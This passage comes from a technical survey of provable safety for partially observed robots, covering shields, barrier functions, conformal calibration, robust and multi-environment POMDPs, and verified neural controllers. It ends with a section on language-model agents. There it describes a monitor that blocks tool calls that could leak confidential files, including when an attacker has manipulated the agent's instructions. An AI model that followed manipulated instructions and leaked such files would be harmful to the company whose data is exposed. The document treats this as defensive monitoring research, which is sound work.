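| CPFT-DPW, time step 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| CPFT-DPW, time step 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Reference only | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
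| Reference and safety filter | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Reference and information gathering | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| All three layers | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Without the filter, the Lightdark robot localised itself by driving into the unsafe area in 97 of 100 runs. Without information gathering, the filter kept the Antenna robot safe, but the robot usually got stuck. In Lightdark, shorter time steps let the tree-search planners correct course more often and keep the robot safer, but made their planning horizon too short to account for the value of a detour to gather information.

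The comparison with tree search is weaker evidence than the comparison between the layers. The planners earned reward for being close to the goal, although in both tasks the robot must first move away from the goal to locate itself. Vahs and colleagues also took the planners' settings from an earlier paper instead of tuning them for these tasks.

In a third task, called Bumper, the robot can locate itself only by bumping into walls, with a sensor that is wrong 1% of the time. With η = 1, it reached the goal in 96% of runs and stayed safe in 97%. Lowering η to 0.4 let it postpone information gathering and shortened the average path from 7.1 to 4.2 metres, but the share of safe runs fell to 88%. Sometimes the filter blocked the input that the other layers proposed, and the robot stood still until time ran out. In one such case, it escaped after the program switched to the direction in which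 W falls fastest, but there is no proof that this always works.

The hardware trial used a platform that floats on air bearings to imitate weightlessness in two dimensions. It detected wall impacts with its accelerometers and received its velocity from a motion-capture system, with artificial noise added. The belief had 8,000 particles, and the filter ran 50 times a second. Vahs and colleagues had trained W entirely in simulation. In one run, the platform bumped into the top wall after 12 seconds to reduce uncertainty about its vertical position, passed through a narrow corridor, and bumped into a wall again at 41 seconds to reduce uncertainty about its horizontal position before it entered the goal. In another scenario, it needed one bump from one starting point and three from another. These runs show that the method is fast enough for a real robot, but Vahs and colleagues give no success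 rate for the trial.

### What the safety bound is worth

The filter's guarantee covers one interval between measurements. Vahs and colleagues multiply the probabilities over M intervals to guarantee safety with probability at least (1 − δ)ᴹ. At 0.99 per interval, this bound falls to 0.605 after 50 measurements, or ten seconds at five measurements a second. In Bumper, the researchers lowered the per-interval probability to 0.9 because the robot would otherwise not have moved at all from its initial belief. Over the full ten seconds, this guarantees safety with a probability of only 0.005. The robot stayed safe in 87 to 97% of runs, depending on the settings, so the bound accounts for almost none of its observed safety.

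The multiplication also assumes that each interval's guarantee still holds for runs that have been safe so far. The proof does not establish this, because the filter may ignore a different 1% of the particles in every interval. Adding the risks does not require this assumption and gives a safety probability of at least 0.5 over 50 intervals.

To guarantee 95% over 50 measurements, the risk per interval must be

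1 − 0.95^(1/50) ≈ 0.001,

which takes at least 975 particles. With exactly 975, the filter may not disregard a single one. The formula printed in the paper has a misprint, 1 − δ_a^(1/M), where δ_a is the total permitted risk. A designer who used it with δ_a = 0.05 would set the risk per interval at 0.058 and end up with a guarantee of 5% instead of 95%.

### Assumptions behind the bound

**Independent particles.** The proof assumes that the particles are independent draws from the true belief. *Independent Resampling Sequential Monte Carlo Algorithms* (Lamberti, Petetin and colleagues, 2016) shows that after resampling, any finite set of particles is dependent and comes from a somewhat different distribution. Suppose only five of 1,000 particles are compatible with a bump. Resampling makes about 200 copies of each. If these were treated as 1,000 independent draws, conformal prediction would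 allow a bound at 99.9%, but five draws support at most 5/6, or 83%. Lamberti and colleagues draw a fresh intermediate set for every particle, which removes the dependence but not the difference in distribution. For sets of 8,000, this takes 64 million draws per measurement. Vahs and colleagues mention this remedy but use low-variance resampling, in which a single random number determines all the draws.

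**Inputs that do not favour the particles.** Conformal prediction also requires the true state to be exchangeable with the particles, but the filter chooses its input to keep these particular particles safe. Suppose a robot must move as far right and up as it can, with a hazard beyond a line in each direction, and its horizontal and vertical positions are independent. With 19 particles and δ = 0.05, the filter keeps all 19 safe and lets the robot advance until the outermost particle in each direction is almost at the line. The robot's true position is further right than every particle with probability 1/20, and further up with the same probability. Its risk is therefore close to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, rather than 5%. For a fixed δ, the excess shrinks as the number of particles grows.

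**A program that always has a solution.** If some particles are just left of one hazard and others just right of another, there may be no input that is safe for both groups. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) points out that the reciprocal barrier also requires ever stronger inputs near the boundary. So and colleagues' formula requires a Lightdark particle at distance h from the unsafe area to retreat at a speed of about 0.0001/h. At h = 0.00001 this speed is 10, the fastest action used in training. A particle will rarely get that close, but when speed is limited, the chance is never zero.

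Vahs and colleagues assume that a measurement never causes an unsafe jump in the belief, and they report that they saw none in their tests. Such a jump would occur if the disregarded 1% of the particles were inside the unsafe set when a reading arrived that was 20 times as likely there as elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the robot is in the unsafe set would rise from 1% to 17% before the filter could react.

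The progress guarantee is also limited, because the proof that W falls holds for the exact value function, whereas the robot uses a neural network's approximation. Vahs and colleagues tested the approximation on a toy problem with two particles on a line. They sampled 10,000 random beliefs, and the finite-time condition held for 95% of those in which the robot was not yet localised. Every simulated run still ended with the robot localised. They did not repeat the test for beliefs with thousands of particles.

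The proof also assumes that localisation is permanent, but noise spreads the particles again as soon as the robot leaves the wall. A robot that has to cross a wide hall could lose track of its position on the way, return to the wall and repeat this forever.

### Calibrating on whole runs

*Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) applies conformal prediction to complete runs, so its safety bound does not weaken with every measurement. Jahanshahi and Chen simulate 500 runs of a robot that measures only its position, and record the largest error of its state estimate in each run. By the ranking argument, the error in a new run stays below 0.0742 at every sampling time with probability at least 95%. They enlarge the obstacles to allow for this error and its possible growth between samples, and compute a barrier function for the estimated state.

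Because each run counts as one draw, the 95% guarantee covers all five seconds, or 250 sampling intervals. If the guarantee were 95% per interval, multiplying over 250 intervals would leave about three in a million for the whole run. The true state must be known during the calibration runs, for example from a simulator. The guarantee covers only avoidance, and it no longer holds if the filter's quadratic program has no solution. Jahanshahi and Chen also compute their barrier function on a grid, so the limit on the number of dimensions still applies.

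Calibration data also depend on the controller that produced them. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model predicts that a positive input moves the system away from the unsafe set, when it actually moves the system closer. During calibration the input is always negative, so every run is safe. The designer then adds the measured model error to the barrier condition as a safety margin. With this margin, the filter applies a large positive input near the boundary, which drives the system into the unsafe set.

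Recalibrating with the new controller changes the controller again. Jahanshahi and Chen propose repeating the calibration until the error bound settles. The problem does not arise in their example because the control input cancels out of the estimation error. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead add an allowance at each update for how much changing the controller can increase the error, so the guarantee carries over from one controller to the next.

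## When the model of the environment is wrong or estimated

Every guarantee described so far assumes that the real environment is an instance of the model. The model must therefore contain every state the robot can be in, every transition that can occur and every observation each state can produce. The starting support must include the robot's true starting state, and AVOID and REACH must contain the states the designer intended. A model checker cannot test any of these conditions because it has access only to the model.

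### Errors that do no harm

A model with the wrong transition probabilities still gives valid almost-sure guarantees if its transition graph is right. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* defines two ways in which a model with transition function P′ can approximate a real environment with transition function P:

- **Graph-preserving.** P(s, a, s′) > 0 exactly when P′(s, a, s′) > 0.
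- **Over-approximating.** Whenever P(s, a, s′) > 0, also P′(s, a, s′) > 0.

A graph-preserving model has exactly the same transitions as the real environment, while an over-approximating model has all of those and possibly others. The paper proves that a reach-avoid shield computed from a graph-preserving model also works in the real environment. For a shield that only enforces avoidance, an over-approximating model is enough. However, the sentence introducing this second result reverses the condition, requiring every transition in the model to exist in the real environment. A model could meet that condition and still leave out the fall down the stairs. In their 2025 paper, Carr and colleagues reverse the formula instead, but explain it correctly in the next sentence.

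If the model includes transitions that the real environment lacks, the avoidance guarantee still holds, because the support that the shield tracks can only become too large. The support always contains the robot's true state, and the shield never lets it include an AVOID state. The guarantee of reaching the goal may fail, because the path to the goal may rely on a transition that does not exist. Suppose the model of the two doors includes the rare conclusive signals, but the real sensor never produces them. The shield permits only listening until such a signal arrives, so the agent stays safe but listens for ever.

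The same reasoning applies to the other parts of the model:

| Part of the model | Avoidance still holds with | Avoidance can fail with |
|---|---|---|
| States | Extra states | A missing state |
| Transitions | Extra transitions | A missing transition |
| Observations | Extra possible readings | A missing reading |
| Starting support | Too many states | Too few states |
| AVOID | Too many states | Too few states |

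Arrival is also guaranteed if the model's starting support or AVOID set is larger than the real one, provided a winning policy still exists. REACH can safely be smaller than the real goal set, but if it is larger, the robot may stop somewhere that isn't a goal.

A model can merge several real situations into one state. For example, it can leave out whether the floor is wet if it allows the robot to slip everywhere. But this caution shrinks the winning region. If the model allows every action to lead anywhere, no support outside the goal is winning.

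### One missing transition

Suppose a robot patrols a ledge, and its model says that every step leads to the next cell. In reality, each step carries a 0.001 probability of slipping over the edge. The probability of at least one slip in n steps is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of at least one slip is 1% over 10 steps, 63% over 1,000 and 99.3% over 5,000. The shield permits all these steps because they are safe in the model. If the model included the slip, the shield would keep the robot off the ledge, even if the slip's probability were set to 0.2 or 0.000001. A missing transition therefore does more damage than a badly wrong probability. It is also easy to overlook, since a test of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of showing no slip.

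Small errors in the model have a limited effect over a short run. If the model's predictions for each step are off by a total probability of at most ε, the probability of success over T steps is off by at most T · ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 20, that is at most two percentage points. This bound doesn't help with an almost-sure guarantee, which has no time limit.

A missing transition can also corrupt the tracked support. In the model of the corridor robot, entering the east corridor from the lobby always succeeds, so the support becomes {east}. If the real robot drifts into the west corridor instead, it still observes "corridor", as the model predicts, so nothing reveals that the support is wrong. The shield then permits a left turn because it is safe in the east corridor, but in the west corridor the turn sends the robot down the stairs.

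If the robot gets stuck in the doorway and still observes the lobby, the update gives

{east} ∩ {lobby} = ∅

The support is empty, and Bayes' rule would divide by zero. A program that applies the definition of a shield literally now permits every action, because an empty support has no successors outside the winning region. The program must treat an empty support as an alarm. It can stop the robot, if stopping is safe, or reset the support to all states that match the current observation. Here the reset gives {lobby}, which is correct and winning. When many states produce the same observation, the new support may be losing.

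An observation that is impossible under the model proves that the model is wrong. An observation does more harm if the model allows it only in the wrong state, because the agent then rules out the true state without detecting an error. Suppose the two-door agent receives a correct conclusive signal with probability 1% per attempt, and the opposite signal with probability 0.01%, but the model omits this second possibility. The first conclusive signal is then wrong with probability 0.0001/0.0101, or about 1%. When it is wrong, the agent removes the true state from its support and opens the wrong door, so a policy that is almost-sure under the model succeeds only about 99% of the time.

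### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

Threshold guarantees depend on the probabilities themselves, which designers rarely know exactly. A robust POMDP allows a set of values for them, and a robust policy must meet the threshold for the worst values in the set. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which every possible transition has an interval of probabilities that starts above zero. All POMDPs in the set therefore have the same transition graph and the same winning region, so the intervals matter only for thresholds and costs.

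Suppose a designer knows only that listening at the two doors is right between 79% and 90% of the time. With the best estimate of 85%, an agent that waits for a lead of two opens the safe door with probability 0.97. With 79%, the probability is

0.79² / (0.79² + 0.21²) ≈ 0.93

To guarantee 0.95, the agent must wait for a lead of three, which raises the worst case to 0.98. If the reliability really is 85%, this takes about 1.6 extra signals on average.

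To find robust controllers, Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues compute a finite-state controller for one POMDP in the set, find the POMDP in the set on which that controller does worst, and repeat the process with that POMDP. They use a neural network to help find the controllers, so nothing guarantees that each one improves on the last. But they can compute the worst-case cost of any finite-state controller exactly, which gives a guaranteed bound on its cost for every POMDP in the set.

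Some robust models also allow a transition to have probability zero, so the designer need not know whether it exists. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, show that such models are equivalent to games against an opponent, usually called nature. The agent picks an action, and nature responds by choosing among the extreme points of the permitted probabilities. By randomising, nature can produce any mixture of these points. The translation works in both directions, so known results about games carry over:

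| Task | Agent and nature see the state | Only nature sees it | Neither sees it fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid almost surely | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Reach almost surely | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete | Open |
| Reach limit-surely | Linear time | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Reach with a threshold | In NP and coNP | Undecidable | Undecidable |

When nature sees the state, the almost-sure problem is no harder in this classification than for an ordinary POMDP. However, the input size counts every extreme point, and there can be very many. An action with 20 possible outcomes, each with a probability between 0 and 0.1, has 184,756 extreme points.

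These results assume that nature chooses the probabilities separately for each state and action (rectangularity) and can change them at every step (dynamic uncertainty). Many algorithms for robust POMDPs rely on both assumptions, but dynamic uncertainty can be far too pessimistic. Suppose a robot has to turn left at a ledge but doesn't know whether its steering is wired normally or in reverse. If the wiring is fixed, the robot can learn which it is by trying a turn in an open space, and then pass the ledge safely. If nature can rewire the robot after every command, the test is useless, and the guaranteed probability of passing the ledge is zero.

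### One controller for several models

The steering problem needs a finite set of models, one of which is true and does not change. This is called a multi-environment POMDP or a hidden-model POMDP. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, give the example of experts who disagree about how to protect an endangered bird. Nobody knows how likely each expert is to be right, so the policy has to work for all of their models.

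For almost-sure guarantees, the methods from earlier sections can already handle several possible models. The designer builds one POMDP whose states are pairs (s, i) of a state and a model number, where i never changes. The starting support contains every i. Since only the support matters, the designer doesn't need to assign probabilities to the models. A policy that wins in this combined POMDP wins in every model, and the combined POMDP's shield also works in every model. However, the combined POMDP has n times as many states for n models, which can make the search much slower. It may also have no winning policy even if each model has one. This happens in the two-door example with ordinary signals, where the model number is the side the hazard is on.

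The problem is easier when the agent sees the state and only the model is unknown. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for two environments. After restricting the agent to a suitable part of the model, it can alternate between a policy for each environment, following each for as many steps as there are states, so that it keeps getting chances to reach its goal whichever environment is real. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) shows that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the number of environments is arbitrary, and that policies may be exponentially large.

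A policy that maximises the worst-case reward or probability of success may have to randomise. An agent that must open one of the two doors without listening has a worst-case success probability of 0 if it always picks the same door, and 0.5 if it tosses a coin. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proves that for n models and a fixed number of steps, a random choice among n deterministic policies is enough. Deciding whether some policy reaches a given worst-case reward is PSPACE-complete, as it is for a single POMDP.

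Their algorithm keeps a separate belief for each model. It eliminates a model as soon as the agent makes an observation that is impossible under that model, which leaves the belief's support empty. If it eliminates every model, the real environment was not in the set.

Planning still takes a lot of computation. On a navigation problem with 48 states and two possible environments, Brice and colleagues' program took 0.02 seconds to plan two steps ahead and 914 seconds to plan six. It solved a problem with 574 states and 35 environments for five steps, but never reached more than seven steps on any problem.

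Bovy and colleagues measured how much longer it takes to find one robust policy than to solve all the models separately. Their robot had to find the one good rock on a three-by-three grid. Finding the robust policy took 2.1 times as long with two candidate rocks, 18 times with three, and 65 times with four. But the robust policies earned almost as much reward as policies designed for a known model, and far more than a policy designed for the wrong one.

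A faster approach is to search only for finite-state controllers, without claiming to find the best policy. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, illustrate this with a robot that must get past an obstacle in one of three places. The robot can detect only whether the obstacle is in its current row, and wind sometimes blows it off course. Each controller designed for one layout hits the obstacle at least once on average in another layout. A robust controller with two memory states identifies the layout, and its worst-case chance of hitting the obstacle is about 2%.

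The method repeatedly finds the model in which the current controller does worst and adjusts the controller to do better there. To avoid checking every model separately, it merges transitions that are the same in many models. It can therefore evaluate the worst case exactly for sets of up to 131,000 models.

Testing a controller on a sample of models is a poor substitute for accounting for all of them. In a problem with 12,000 obstacle layouts, researchers picked ten and designed a controller for each. The best of these scored at least −180 on all ten layouts, but its worst score across the full set was −284. Their method, which used all 12,000 layouts, found a controller that never scored below −206.

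*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes Lexpop, a method that trains a neural network on the worst models found so far, extracts a finite-state controller from it and evaluates that controller exactly. The table compares Lexpop's worst-case scores with those of the 2025 method. Each score is an average over the middle half of ten one-hour runs, and higher is better.

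| Problem | States | Models | 2025 method | Lexpop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299 | 295 |
| Obstacles | 380 | 12,000 | −205 | −218 |
| Network | 4,000 | 140 | 3.51 | 3.78 |
| Avoid | 13,000 | 1,600 | −174 | −163 |
| Drone | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Avoid, large | 45,000 | 7,056 | −228 | −171 |
| Moving obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2,114 | −87 |

The older method does better on the two smallest problems, and Lexpop does better on the rest. The differences are largest for the drone and the moving obstacles, partly because the older method was so slow on those problems that the researchers limited it to one memory state. Each score is a guarantee that covers only the models in the set.

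### Estimating the model from data

A designer can also estimate the probabilities by counting how often each transition occurs. The Clopper–Pearson method turns such a count into an interval that contains the true probability at a chosen confidence level. For example, if listening at the doors was right in 170 of 200 tests, the 95% interval runs from about 0.79 to 0.90, which is the range used above.

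A model needs many such intervals, and all of them must be right at once. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to divide the permitted error δ by the number of possible transitions. A model with 100 states and 4 actions has 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 possible transitions, so for an overall confidence of 95%, each interval may be wrong with probability at most 0.00000125.

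This makes rare transitions expensive to bound. If a transition never occurs in n attempts, the upper end of its interval is

1 − (γ/2)^(1/n),

where γ is the permitted error for that interval. To bring this below 0.001 for a single transition at 95% confidence takes about 3,700 attempts. With the error divided among 40,000 transitions, it takes about 14,300 attempts for each state and action, or 5.7 million in total. Even then, the transition could still occur within 1,000 steps with a probability of up to 63%. To bring that probability below 1%, the designer would need about 1.4 million attempts for each state and action.

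If a transition has never been observed, the upper end of its probability interval stays above zero however many attempts are made. A single observation proves that a transition exists, so data can confirm the transitions that a robot needs to reach its goal, but no finite amount of data can rule out an unexpected one that leads to harm. An almost-sure guarantee therefore needs some other source for the transition graph, such as physics or the design of the building. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* treats the graph as known where the specification depends on it. If the interval of a possible transition starts at zero, the lower end can be replaced by a small positive number.

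The result is a guarantee with two probabilities. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) gives this guarantee for agents that observe the state directly. With probability at least 1 − β over the data, the policy performs at least as well in the real environment as calculated. If β is 0.05 and the calculated probability of success is 0.9, then before anyone collects the data, the probability that the robot will succeed is at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. But if a thousand robots use a model learned from the same data, an unlucky data set affects them all, so the 5% risk does not average out across them.

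Counting transitions between states requires knowing the true state, which the robot cannot observe. The data must also cover the whole model. *Missingness-MDPs* (2026), which estimates how often parts of the state are missing from an agent's observations, assumes that the data-collection policy has a positive probability of visiting every state. It also reserves part of the permitted error in case some state appears too rarely in the data. For the corridor robot, these states include the bottom of the stairs, so its designer would want to collect the data in a simulator, and would then also have to assume that the simulator is accurate.

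Scarbro and Mangal assume that the transition probabilities are known and build a shield from interval estimates of how often the robot's perception gives each reading in each state. Since the exact rates are uncertain, the shield tracks a set of beliefs instead of a single one. It permits an action only if the action is safe with at least a chosen probability under every belief in the set. At the two doors, after a lead of two, the probability that the favoured side is correct is between 0.93 and 0.99. If the required probability is 0.95, the shield does not yet permit opening a door.

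Their shield also allows the error rates to vary within the intervals from one step to the next. This protects against changing conditions and avoids reprocessing the whole history, but makes the shield more cautious. Suppose the agent hears "left" three times and "right" once. If the reliability is a single fixed number between 0.79 and 0.90, the belief in "left" is at least 0.93. If the reliability can vary, the minimum falls to 0.86, because the three "left" signals could have a reliability of 0.79 and the "right" signal 0.90.

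Computing the exact set of beliefs is intractable, so Scarbro and Mangal enclose it in a larger, simpler set, which they update by linear programming. The guarantee covers a limited number of steps, and the method is practical only for their smaller models. For larger ones, they track a sample of the possible beliefs instead. This is faster, but the sample may miss the worst belief, so the guarantee no longer applies.

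## When the policy or the perception is a neural network

Many robots choose their actions with one neural network and interpret camera images with another. If the designer trains only the policy and puts it behind a correct shield, the avoidance guarantee still holds, because it covers every choice among the permitted actions. Guaranteeing that the robot reaches its goal still requires a fair policy or a separate check. Without a shield, a trained policy has no guarantee until someone verifies it. Trained perception is harder, because the shield relies on what the robot perceives.

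### Checking a recurrent network through a controller

Since a policy for a POMDP needs memory, designers often train a recurrent network. After every observation, the network updates a vector of real numbers, called the hidden state, and uses it to compute the action probabilities. The hidden state can take infinitely many values, so a model checker cannot build the finite Markov chain it needs. Simulation can only estimate the failure rate. Hudák and colleagues evaluate their networks in 512 simulated runs. Even if none of those runs failed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be almost 0.6%.

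Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, took a detour. They trained a network, turned it into a finite-state controller and checked the controller. In that version, a person had to design the controller's memory for each application. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, derive the memory from the network itself:

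1. Train the recurrent network.
2. Insert a small extra network that compresses the hidden state into k neurons, each with the value −1, 0 or 1. This leaves at most 3ᵏ memory states. Simulate runs and record which memory state follows which.
3. Combine the resulting controller with the POMDP and run a model checker.
4. If the check fails, find the critical pairs of memory state and environment state, and measure how random the controller's choices are there. If they are close to random, the network has probably not learned what to do, so train it further from those states. If they are definite, give the controller more memory.

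One paragraph of the paper swaps the two remedies in step 4, but its example follows the version above. There, three states look alike, and a controller with one memory state always goes up. It reaches the goal with probability one third, but the requirement is 0.9. Its choices are deterministic, so the method adds memory. With two memory states, the controller alternates between up and down and meets the requirement.

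The additional training examples come from a policy that sees the true state, which limits what the network can learn from them. In the two-door problem, this policy opens the safe door immediately, so its examples never include listening. A network that imitates it can only guess which door is safe, however many counterexamples the model checker supplies.

In the largest test, a robot had to cross a grid without hitting fixed or moving obstacles. The model had 160,000 states, and the method took about two and a quarter hours to find a controller with nine memory states that succeeds with probability 0.98. The solver PRISM-POMDP ran out of memory on a version with only 625 states. On two problems that another solver could handle, Carr and colleagues report expected costs for the extracted controllers that are 9% and 10% higher than that solver's, although they describe their results as within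 2% of the optimum. The optimum for the largest problems is unknown.

The proven probability of 0.98 applies to the extracted controller, not to the network. The controller imitates the network on the simulated runs, but it can behave differently from the network elsewhere because its memory has been compressed. The guarantee therefore holds only if the robot runs the controller, even if the network did better in simulation.

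Carr and colleagues extract controllers from recurrent networks and pass every one to a model checker, so a controller that meets the specification has the same kind of guarantee as one from CPLUS. Chakraborty and colleagues write that such extraction methods provide no formal guarantees, which is true of the extraction step on its own. Carr and colleagues cannot guarantee that any controller will ever pass the check. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), which presents the same loop of training, extracting, evaluating and improving, points out that every method for this undecidable problem is incomplete.

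Hudák and colleagues' program Lexpop, described earlier for sets of models, also handles single POMDPs. It trains the network by reinforcement learning on the robot's own observations, so the network can learn that gathering information is useful. To extract a controller, it trains a second network whose memory can take only a fixed number of values, and queries it for every combination of memory state and observation. The controller therefore covers every case, whereas a memory table built from recorded runs can lack an entry for a rare observation.

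The table compares Lexpop with SAYNT, the program that alternates between PAYNT and Storm. SAYNT had 30 minutes per problem, and Lexpop took roughly as long. The first three rows show the probability of reaching the goal, and the last two show rewards.

| Problem | States | SAYNT, verified | Lexpop's network, simulated | Lexpop's controller, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept 16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
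| Evade 17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Maze 10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.54 |
| Rocks 16 | 11,000 | −36.9 | −48.2 | −48.7 |

On the three largest of these problems, replacing the network with a controller that has only three memory states lowered performance by at most three percentage points, and Lexpop's controllers still did much better than SAYNT's. On Rocks, SAYNT did better because it makes full use of a model that is small enough to analyse.

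A controller falls further short of the network's performance when it has to work for many models. On the larger of the two Avoid problems, the gap widened as the network improved. The second network performed as well as the original once Hudák and colleagues let its memory take continuous values again. The restriction on memory therefore caused the gap, but it also makes the controller verifiable.

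### When a classifier removes the true state

A POMDP model needs the probability of each observation in each state, but nobody can list all possible camera images. Designers therefore often use a neural network to turn each image into a label and treat the label as the observation.

Suppose a sign distinguishes the two corridors, and the network labels them correctly 99% of the time. If the model treats the labels as exact, a robot in the west corridor that receives the label "east" narrows its support from {east, west} to {east}. As with the wrong conclusive signal at the two doors, the robot has ruled out its true state, so the shield permits a left turn and the robot falls down the stairs. The robot starts in the west corridor half the time, so a policy that succeeds with probability 1 in the model fails in 0.5% of runs.

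The designer can instead include every possible error in the model. The label "east" can then occur in both corridors, so reading the sign no longer narrows the support. The corridor robot can still win by driving back to the lobby, provided it recognises the lobby without error. The taxiing aircraft from the section on shields had no such alternative, because no support was winning once the model included its camera's errors.

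A belief update can use a classifier's output without assuming that it is correct. In *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026) feed a classifier's probabilities directly into the update. One of their examples is a car that has to recognise a traffic light by camera and an ambulance by sound. They prove that their update agrees with the standard one if the classifier is exact. Because a network's confidence often doesn't match its accuracy, they also ignore uncertain predictions or give them less weight. This made the planner more robust to corrupted images in their experiments, but the proof doesn't cover inexact classifiers.

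A POMDP also assumes that, given the states, an error in one image doesn't make the same error more likely in the next. Suppose the agent at the two doors uses a camera that is right 85% of the time, but a smear on the lens makes it repeat its first label. After eight identical labels, the agent calculates a risk of less than one in a million, while the true risk is still 15%.

### Prediction sets and their coverage

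Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, let the classifier return a set of states instead of a single one. They choose the set with conformal prediction, the ranking method described earlier for particles. At 99% coverage, the set for a new image contains the true state with probability at least 0.99. The shield permits an action only if it would permit that action in every state in the set.

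The experiment used a simulated wheeled robot to stand in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. Five ranges of distance from the line and three ranges of heading give 15 states. Of the 5,500 images collected at random positions, 15% were used for calibration.

Coverage is an average over images, so it does not guarantee that the sets are reliable for each state. If 1% of the images show the aircraft at the edge of the taxiway, the sets could miss the true state in all of them and still reach 99% coverage. Jahanshahi and Chen acknowledge the same limit for their error bound, which holds on average over runs but not necessarily for a particular state or trajectory. Coverage also applies to one image at a time, so over 30 images the probability that every set contains the true state could be as low as 70%.

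The new images must also be exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that every order of the combined collection is equally likely. The shield can violate this assumption by changing how often the aircraft visits each position. Like Jahanshahi and Chen, Scarbro and colleagues propose recalibrating with the new controller, but they leave open whether this would establish the guarantee they want.

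Their main theorem covers only agents with perfect perception. If the shield permits only actions with a risk of at most λ, and the agent never runs out of permitted actions, the probability of harm within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

At the paper's strictest setting, λ = 0.1, this bound is 96% for 30 steps, so the guarantee would be almost vacuous even with a flawless camera.

In 2026, Scarbro and Mangal compared the prediction-set shield with their own belief-tracking shields on taxiing runs of 20 steps, and no shield made the aircraft reliably safe with this camera. When they tuned every shield for the fewest failures, 12.5% of runs with prediction sets failed, 85.5% got stuck, and 2% finished safely. With the shield that considers every belief consistent with the error intervals, 32% failed and 46% got stuck. When they tuned for the most safe runs instead, 25% of runs finished safely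 with prediction sets and 38% with a shield that tracks a single belief.

The interval shield's formal bound is also weak over long runs. If every permitted action is safe with probability at least 0.95, the lower bound on the probability of staying safe for 20 steps is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Scarbro and Mangal measure error rates separately for each state, so their rates remain valid under a new policy, which is an advantage over prediction sets. The policy affects how often the aircraft is near the edge, but not how often the network misreads an image taken there. Fog or new runway markings are more serious because they change the error rates, possibly pushing them outside the measured intervals.

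*When Environments Shift* (2026) warns that safety guarantees may no longer hold if conditions such as traffic density, visibility or social norms change after training. According to Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, existing methods that adapt to arbitrary changes generally provide no probabilistic guarantee for the controller, while some that allow for a range of changes require exact knowledge of that range.

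### Agents that work with software and the web

A language-model agent acts by calling tools that read files, open web pages or send messages. A reach-avoid task for such an agent is easy to state in words. For example, REACH could mean that a vendor has received a contract, and AVOID that someone outside the company has received a confidential file. A proof also requires defining the states and the transitions between them.

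Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026) argue in *State-Centric Decision Process* that web pages and terminals provide neither states nor transitions. They produce text, and the right way to sort that text into states depends on the task. Two browsing histories may be equivalent for an agent that summarises a shop's website but not for one that has to pay at the checkout. Jeong and colleagues reject a POMDP as a solution because its belief update requires the missing states and transitions.

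One paper proposes that the agent create the states as it works. Before each action, the agent writes a sentence that should be true afterwards, and a language model checks the sentence against the result. On a travel-planning benchmark, plans made this way met 97.4% of the hard constraints, such as budget limits, and 93.8% of the plans met all of them. The paper calls a sentence that passes "certified", but the certificate is only a language model's judgement. The check also comes after the action, so it cannot stop an action that sends a confidential file.

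Jeong and colleagues' objection has less force against a guarantee that covers only avoidance. To keep confidential files inside a company, a monitor needs information about which files and messages contain confidential data and who would receive them, but not a full description of the web. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) build such a monitor in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*. It intercepts each tool call, works out which facts would hold afterwards, and blocks the call if the risk of violating the policy is too high. Like a shield, it protects against any choice the agent makes, even if an attacker has manipulated the agent's instructions.

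The hard part is deciding facts that depend on meaning. In one of their examples, a classifier estimates the probability that a message contains protected information at 0.45 for one message and 0.25 for another. A monitor that compares each number with a threshold of 0.5 lets both through. But if the classifications are independent, the probability that at least one message is sensitive is

1 − 0.55 × 0.75 ≈ 0.59

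If the two cases never occur together, it is 0.70. Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute an upper bound that holds for every possible correlation, so it remains valid when errors repeat, as they did with the smeared lens. The exact calculation grows exponentially, so they replace it with a faster one that can overestimate the risk but never underestimates it.

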